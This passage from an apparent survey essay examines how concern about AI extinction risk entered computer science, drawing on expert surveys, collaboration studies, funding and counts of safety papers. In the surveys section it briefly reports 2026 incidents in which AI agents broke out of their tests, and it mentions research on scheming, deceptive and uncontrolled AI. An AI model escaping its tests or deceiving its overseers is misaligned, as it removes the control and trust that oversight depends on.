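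This result is partly due to the review's method. Engineers call a program "robust" if it copes with noise, so a search for that word was bound to find many papers about noise. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place, as its authors acknowledge. It shows that a great deal of ordinary engineering is called AI safety, but not whether concern about extinction took anything away from research on present harms, because its search terms did not include words such as "fairness" or "discrimination".

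Roytburg and Miller measured who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used lists of keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers, about 6 percent of the total, which supports Carlini's view that both groups are small compared with the rest of the field. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. The similar counts for safety and ethics depend on the choice of conferences, so they don't show whether safety has crowded out ethics. Two of the three specialised conferences, with 1,473 papers between them, are mainly about ethics and society, while the third, on secure machine learning, had only 130.

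Roytburg and Miller mapped collaboration among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers by linking those who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was lower for each community separately, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, because a collaboration between the two communities is included in both of their figures but only once in the total. Out of 1,000 collaborations, about 469 would be between two safety researchers, 362 between two ethics researchers, and 169 between one of each. If the same researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been between the two communities, instead of a sixth.

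The three percentages fit together this closely only if everyone counts as either a safety or an ethics researcher. But Roytburg and Miller classified 2,328 of the 4,564 researchers, or 51 percent, as having a mixed record. They seem to have left these researchers out of the calculation or assigned them to one side, and either choice would make the divide look sharper than it is.

They also report that the links between the communities depend on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of researchers lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration arises because a few people in any field have very many co-authors. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five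 collaborations or fewer, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels, which is a better sign of real separation.

The fact that two communities rarely write papers together doesn't show whether one distracts from the other. They may still compete for the same grants, or they may draw on different people and money. Some researchers have begun to work across the divide. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that different priorities have led to conflict between the groups, but find that the groups largely want the same outcomes. Their co-authors include Krueger and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute.

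## How much of the profession shares the concern

A few hundred AI researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Survey organisers found email addresses for nearly 20,000 researchers who published in six leading AI conferences and journals that year. Hinton has a Turing Award, but that does not mean he speaks for them. Surveys that asked researchers directly have produced results that seem to conflict. In one, half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, but in another only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

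### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers who have made significant and sustained contributions to the field. It did so on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought we would achieve it. Etzioni reported in MIT Technology Review (2016) that 80 Fellows (41 percent) replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

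Russell was one of the 80. He had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. They argued that by his reasoning people should also ignore climate change, and that he could just as well have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe.

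Dafoe and Russell were right that asking researchers when they expect advanced AI does not show whether they fear it. Someone who does not expect it until 2060 may still be afraid of it. But the figure Dafoe and Russell cited was also weak evidence that researchers feared extinction. "On balance bad" could mean mass unemployment, and only 29 of the 100 researchers Bostrom surveyed had replied, so "more than half" may have been as few as 15 people. In November Etzioni apologised for quoting a Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that scientists should judge the risk from data, but did not explain how forecasts of AI's arrival could measure it.

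### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked about the danger directly since 2016, in almost the same words each time. It invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues to respond. That includes many doctoral students, so the surveys reflect the views of working researchers more than those of the senior figures Etzioni polled.

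| Survey carried out | Venues | Respondents (response rate) | Median probability of disaster | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 (10%) | 10% | 2042 |

"Disaster" in the table covers two questions. In 2016 Grace asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the 2022 median for that question was also 5 percent. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from a newer question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 both questions had a median of 5 percent.

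The median hardly reflects how much researchers disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2 percent to the newer question in 2023, more than three times the median of 5 percent. Five researchers who answered 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent would have the same mean and median. A newspaper could truthfully say that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 percent or that researchers on average put it at 16 percent, but readers would not learn from either statement that one of the five thinks disaster more likely than not.

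Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 percent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and removed people they had invited by mistake. Across three versions of the extinction question combined, 51 percent of those who answered gave at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance.

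Alarm may have risen less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests, since the mean for the same question rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if 49 percent of respondents say 10 percent or more and most of the others say 5 or less, the median is likely to be 5. It can then double if a few more people choose 10.

The median estimate of the danger was already 5 percent in 2016, when Hinton and Bengio had signed nothing stronger than a request for research. It was still 5 percent in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. The prominent signatories therefore did not create the concern among their colleagues, and there is little sign that they immediately increased it. Researchers' opinions on timing and danger, which Etzioni had treated as one, also did not move together. Between 2022 and 2023 their forecast for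 when machines would outperform people moved 12 years earlier, but their median estimate of the danger did not change.

### The researchers who did not reply

In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of the researchers invited replied, and 51 percent of those respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. Based on the replies alone, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from about 5 percent, if none of the non-respondents share it, to about 95 percent, if all of them do.

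Either extreme would require opinion to determine almost perfectly which researchers replied. A moderate bias is much more plausible, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. In the example, if worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be 25 percent instead of 40, and if they were four times as likely, it would be 14 percent.

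In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives evidence against a large bias in who answered the survey. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not tell that the survey would ask about extinction. The organisers paid respondents, generally $50, which gave people who did not care about the subject a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so very few quit because of the questions about extinction.

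The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People whose first degree was from Asia replied at 84 percent of the overall rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower reply rate made the results slightly less alarming. If worried researchers were one and a half times as likely to reply, an effect about as large as that of gender, the true share in the example would be 31 percent.

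In another check, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents are unlikely to have filled in a 15-minute survey because they feared extinction. Their median answer was still 5 percent, so the headline figure probably isn't the result of AI safety enthusiasts being more likely to respond.

This check does not show whether sceptics stayed away. In 2024 the organisers asked those who declined to take part for their reasons, but only 12 gave any. Two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research, including drawing attention away from "systemic problems". The check also makes the result less impressive as expert opinion, because a researcher who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines may know a great deal about neural networks, but her estimate of 5 percent is close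 to a guess. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

All these checks come from the survey's own organisers, and most concern 2023, when the response rate was higher than in 2024. They make a figure of 6 percent very hard to believe, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 40 percent from 30 percent.

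### Why other surveys give different answers

Results can differ greatly depending on which experts are surveyed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. But the panel included policy advisers and two employees of an Australian bank, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, and AI-assisted fraud could cause such a loss without bringing humanity close to extinction.

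Samples are even less informative when people join because they already care about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, which organisers put to the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. The interview organisers found people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is unrepresentative, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Company researchers still matter because they see new systems first. The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few of them, since the leading companies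 now publish less at the venues where the surveys find participants.

The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A machine better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the gap as a serious limitation of expert surveys, and also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. In the 2024 survey the gap was still 56 years.

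Estimates of extinction may be even less stable. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than when people were asked the usual question. Grace replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means 0.0001 percent and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5. That is a fair defence of the median, but it does not explain why the answers differed so much.

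Survey answers also depend on whether the question lists dangers or asks people to name their own. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Their response rate was 4 percent, so non-response is an even bigger problem than in the AI Impacts surveys. But the two results are compatible, as Portfolio points out. A researcher may think an existential catastrophe quite possible and still worry more about something else.

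AAAI's 2009 presidential panel had reported scepticism, and in 2025 the association surveyed researchers for another presidential panel report. About two thirds of the 475 respondents worked in universities. Some 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 70 percent opposed halting research on it until full safety and control mechanisms existed. Yet 77 percent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly. These answers suggest that the researchers are cautious but do not want to stop. They cannot be converted into a probability of disaster, because someone who doubts that existing methods will produce general intelligence may still fear the methods that replace them.

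For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks, which treat AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about drives. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Ignorance may make people complacent, but people who find a subject implausible also have little reason to study it. Familiarity does not guarantee agreement either. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 25 leading researchers who work on automating AI research were divided over whether an intelligence explosion was possible and how dangerous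 it would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks about AI's dangers separately from its timing. It repeatedly polls a panel of AI experts and compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that in 2026 it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population. This is much narrower than the AI Impacts question, which also covers a permanent loss of power, even if nobody dies. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polls the best attempt it knows of to put numbers on the subject. It concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but finds the odds worryingly high.

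In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. Expecting slow progress does not seem to explain the superforecasters' lower estimate. In spring 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The 2022 and 2026 groups were not identical, so the comparison is only suggestive.

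Even the Forecasting Research Institute has misreported a number because of how it worded a question. It asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after a reader noticed.

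### Where a majority exists

Most researchers now want more work on AI safety. In 2016, 47 percent of the AI Impacts respondents wanted the field to give it higher priority, and by December 2024 the figure was 72 percent. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68 percent in a separate survey from late 2019. This is the clearest change over time, and it was well under way before ChatGPT. But the 2019 survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which a researcher could want without worrying about extinction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) reports that respondents to the same survey were considerably optimistic about the effects of human-level AI, and that their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2 percent.

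Roughly half of the researchers who reply to AI Impacts surveys think the chance of disaster is at least 10 percent. Even with a moderate bias in who replies, a large minority of the profession probably holds this view, and possibly a small majority. A researcher who says 10 percent still thinks there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. But Hinton and Bengio are not unusual among their colleagues in saying that the danger is real.

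The senior computer scientists who raised the concern have much less support for their remedies. In 2024, respondents were asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5 to 9 percent. Researchers were also more worried about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. About 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

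These answers are almost two years old and predate the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their tests. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, and nearly 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll cannot show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, because it had so few respondents and used different questions.

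## How far the concern has entered academic computer science

To last in universities, a subject needs posts, funding, somewhere to publish and a place in teaching, as well as researchers who take it seriously. In 2015, research on advanced AI risk had one round of 37 grants and very little else. By 2026, about one paper in twelve at two of the largest machine learning conferences was about AI safety. But the field still relied heavily on private donors, and much of the work had moved to companies and non-profits.

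### Russell's centre at Berkeley

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, that the center would develop Russell's idea that machines should learn what people want.

The main donor to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with strong ties to effective altruism. It gave $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) shows how little other funding there was. Russell thought the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency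 and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Existing plans would soon use up most of that, and he did not intend to announce a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for a grant of $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because so many others were competing for those grants.

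Seven other academics joined Russell as partners: three at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at Michigan. One of the Cornell professors, Bart Selman, had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Their possible topics included learning values from several sources at once, such as text and video, and handling words like "health" that nobody can define completely. They also planned to study what human inconsistency means for a machine designed to learn what people value.

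Open Philanthropy wanted to improve the subject's standing as well as pay for research. It expected a centre to make it much easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and hoped that a well-funded one at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within AI and machine learning. But the centre depended on one professor and one donor, because Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic so focused on the danger and no other donor likely to give much in the near future. It gave the centre a 50 percent chance of spending at least $2 million a year within two years while having a "reasonably good reputation" with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

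Russell still directs the centre, according to Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, a profile on a Cambridge University site. The centre's influence has also spread through people who trained at Berkeley, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on his doctorate with Russell and now runs his own alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With former students in posts elsewhere, the subject is much less likely to disappear when Russell retires.

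### Other groups, and Bengio's move outside the university

At Toronto, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud were already professors of machine learning when they turned to AI safety, and both have also worked at Anthropic. At Cambridge, philosophers and policy researchers work alongside computer scientists in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as they do in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, has probably published more on AI safety than most university groups. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count of conference papers since 2019, lists Mila as the leading organisation on 46 of them, although its compilers admit that they credited Mila more generously than they credited companies.

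In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own and could also check the actions of AI agents. He kept his professorship but chose to build the system outside the university.

Cost is one reason a researcher might do this. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, hundreds of millions of dollars and a team of expensive engineers, according to Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". LawZero's first $30 million would not pay for such a model either. But a non-profit can hire a team of engineers for several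 years, while a professor relies mostly on doctoral students who need papers of their own.

### What students learn

Russell and Peter Norvig changed the stated aim of AI in the fourth edition of their textbook (2020). Earlier editions gave the goal as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with the designers supplying the objective. The fourth edition no longer assumes that the machine knows the objective. The machine may be uncertain what people want, and has to learn this while still behaving sensibly.

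For example, a passenger might tell a self-driving car to get her to the airport as quickly as possible. If arrival time is the whole objective, a car that drives at 150 miles an hour performs well. Under the newer definition, her instruction is only evidence about what she wants, and the car should allow for the fact that she probably also wants to arrive safely.

The fourth edition of the field's standard textbook puts Russell's argument about objectives at the start. Over 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the book, according to the Bennett School profile. The change affects the rest of the book less. It covers the problem of a robot with an off switch, but most of its algorithms, such as search, still take the objective as given. Lecturers can also teach those chapters without the first one, so the number of universities indicates only the argument's potential reach among students.

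Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". She said academics used to regard people who worked on it with the suspicion one has of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Much of the training takes place outside degree courses. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years before, and was nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

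### Workshops, conferences and journals

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) observed that AI safety still had no independent conference. Workshops and panels on it had become regular events at larger conferences, including those of AAAI. Fairness research had also begun with a workshop at a large conference, but had held its own conference since 2017. Workshops give researchers an audience, but hiring committees give workshop papers much less weight than papers in the main programme.

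The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, with Russell as president, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, a few days before a government summit on AI there. It met in Paris again in February 2026. As its name suggests, the association wants to include both the AI safety and AI ethics communities, which quarrelled after 2023. Roytburg and Miller addressed its members in their study of how rarely the two communities write papers together.

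By then safety researchers had much less need of a separate conference. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning, language technology or AI in general, and three specialise in ethics and society. About 97 percent of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the seven general conferences. Reviewers there judge safety papers alongside work on other topics, so these papers are good evidence that the profession accepts safety as normal research.

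AI safety still lacks other features of an established discipline. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University notes that the field has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. Researchers also don't agree on what belongs to the field, so anyone counting its papers first has to choose a definition.

### Public and private money

American public funding for the subject is recent and fairly small. In 2023 the NSF, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. The NSF wanted research on systems that stay safe in unforeseen conditions, and excluded projects that would increase safety only as a side effect of better performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers could apply without believing that AI might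 cause human extinction.

The programme gave safety research a public funder's approval, but a private foundation had to help pay for it. Transformer reports that federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on how to handle the arrival of very powerful AI. That is over ten times the NSF programme's total, although only some of Coefficient Giving's money went to universities.

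Open Philanthropy is also by far the most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder in safety papers. In the conference count, its name appears in 120 of them, compared with 10 for the next most frequent philanthropic funder and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 are only about 5 percent of the papers examined, so most published safety research evidently does not depend on Open Philanthropy's grants, at least not directly, though many of the specialised organisations would struggle without them.

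### The share of research papers

The most recent counts put safety papers at about 2 to 12 percent of AI research. Most of the difference comes from how the compilers defined safety and where they looked. ETO defined it very broadly, to include many ideas commonly linked to AI safety and security, and trained a model to find matching articles among academic publications of all kinds. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023. Silva counted only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and classified ordinary reliability separately. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that people overlook addiction and the loss of skills as risks of AI, gives the highest figure. The largest topic in its safety category is "information hazards".

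| Count | What it covers | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research of all kinds, very broad definition of safety | – | about 2% (to 2023) |
| *Brainrot* | Leading machine learning and language conferences, several areas of safety | 9% (2022) | 12% (2025) |
| Silva | Ten conferences, highly capable systems only | 0.5% (2020) | 6.4% (2025) |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three machine learning conferences, advanced AI and misalignment only | 0.3% (2019) | 8.3% (2026) |

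ETO's broad definition gives the lowest share partly because its total includes all AI research, wherever it appeared, and partly because its data end in 2023. In the count in the last row, the share that year was only 1.5 percent, even at leading conferences, but it rose to 4.2 percent in 2024 and 6.1 percent in 2025. The number of papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 so far in 2026, with NeurIPS, one of the three conferences, still to come.

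Silva's figure for 2025 is very close to the 6.1 percent in the other narrow count, but the two are not fully independent because both relied on DeepSeek language models that read only titles and abstracts. Silva checked the results with a model from another developer, and one of the paper's authors reviewed the disagreements. The threshold for how central safety had to be to a paper affected the count more than the choice of model did. A deliberately generous first pass picked out 3,172 safety papers, and a stricter second pass, which asked whether safety was a main aim, kept 2,182, nearly a third fewer.

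Few of these papers are about AI systems that resist their owners. In Silva's count, 72 percent deal with interpretability, training models to behave as intended, or "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, deal with controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, with systems that scheme or deceive, with tests for dangerous abilities, or with biological risks. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a similar pattern, with 657 papers on interpretability, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on control.

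The counts show that computer science has accepted a set of methods that could help prevent loss of control, but they are much weaker evidence that it has accepted Russell's or Hinton's reasons for wanting those methods. A researcher may study interpretability because she fears loss of control and not mention this in the abstract. She may also study it because she finds neural networks interesting, or because she wants to prevent a company's chatbot from producing embarrassing output. The counts also omit workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where some of the more speculative work appears.

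The growth extends beyond a few American and British universities. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024 and also uses the broad definition, lists 11,829 articles with American authors and 6,772 with Chinese ones. Over that period, annual output grew by 66 percent in the United States and by 365 percent in China. Carnegie Mellon University produced the most articles, followed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with Berkeley sixth.

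### Whether departments or an outside movement built the field

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in the *First Monday* issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. On their account, this community built the field and then moved into university departments, among other places. Centres, textbooks and conference papers suggest instead that professors brought the subject into computer science.

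The work began at Princeton, where the same group was also studying how alignment researchers work, according to the notice of a talk at Princeton CITP. Ahmed and colleagues examined safety research itself, along with the forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions that Ahmed also described at the Stanford workshop. These activities support one another. A student finds a forum through a campus reading group, meets forecasts there that make the problem seem urgent, gets career advice, and later writes research that the next students read on the same forum. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they spread the community's ideas to people who have never visited the forums.

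Money could also bring in people from outside the community. In an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), Ahmed said that her study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to such causes. His foundation sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research, and they treated the money as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year. Bankman-Fried's business collapsed that November, but the community kept growing.

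The study describes convincingly how this community works, but it does not measure how many AI safety researchers entered the field this way. Its route to publication was also unusual. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had objected to naming power or had found the papers too negative about the computing community. The editors saw this as a sign that computer science discourages criticism of itself, and they may be right. But people who agree with one another are less likely to notice a generalisation that goes too far, as critics also say of AI safety forums.

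AI safety researchers may not form a single coherent community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected and thought the field was more divided than outsiders might suppose. The interviews show that the disagreement exists, but 17 people are too few to settle how divided the field is.

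The movement and the universities are also less separate than the dispute suggests. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an insider's essay, complains that academics and technology workers founded effective altruism and the rationalist movement around Yudkowsky, and that the field still rewards research more than starting organisations. Many of the academics in effective altruism were philosophers, however, so this does not mean computer science departments deserve the credit. The Berkeley centre is part of the history of both the movement and the universities. A professor who had been writing about the success of AI since 1994 founded it, and a donor close to effective altruism paid for it, explicitly to build a field.

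The conference count is a partial test of how long the outside movement's influence lasted. Its compilers searched the safety papers for links to a list of specialised organisations, training programmes, funders and AI companies' safety teams. They found such links in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of linked papers rose thirtyfold, but their share fell from more than half to about 16 percent. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no visible connection to the listed organisations.

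Research can be influenced without having a visible link. If a student chose interpretability after reading a forum, for example, her acknowledgements would not show it. The compilers also estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, and Ahmed told Hendrix that forum users had sometimes advised one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. Still, hidden links would have to be about two and a half times as common as visible ones for the 2026 share to match that of 2019. Tech Policy Press draws on Ahmed and colleagues to claim that this culture drives much of today's research. That fairly describes how the field began and who funds its specialised organisations, but it probably no longer describes the typical safety paper at a large conference.

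### Research without peer review

A good deal of AI safety research never goes through a university or a journal. People publish it on LessWrong, a forum associated with the rationalist movement, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger wrote in 2023 that when he asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy.

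Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that such work lacks scrutiny from outsiders. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, often reinvent existing methods. A reviewer from language technology could have pointed this out. Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped for a result read too much into the apes' behavior. The paper warns that a small, close group that already expects dangerous AI could make the same mistake. It treats the danger as serious and calls for stronger evidence of it.

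Personal ties make this harder to correct. Many of the field's researchers and donors live near one another in London or around San Francisco, and some are friends, flatmates or couples. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. An outsider can't check this, but an anonymous reviewer without such ties would provide some independent assurance.

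Peer review in computer science is a weak safeguard, however. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the leading models have changed. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them hand the job to chatbots that ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has condemned the practice. Researchers throughout machine learning also post their papers online before review. AI safety differs mainly in that some of its researchers never submit theirs. Forum readers can give detailed criticism within days, but they mostly share the author's background.

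The amount of safety research now done inside companies is hard to measure because companies choose what to publish. In the conference count, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, together at most about a tenth of the total. Under ETO's broad definition, the ten most active companies account for roughly 3 percent of articles. But these counts leave out unpublished work, and Transformer reports that companies and well-funded non-profits are doing more and more of the work to make AI systems safe. A doctoral student's stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, and many researchers believe they need a company job to study the newest models. Transformer adds that access varies even within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

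A company's internal review has a different purpose from peer review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. Researchers who expected a refusal avoided some projects. A former OpenAI researcher also said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. Few people have described these practices publicly, and other companies may behave differently. If these accounts are accurate, the researchers with the best access to advanced systems are among those least free to report their concerns.

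## What the warnings changed, and whether present harms lost attention

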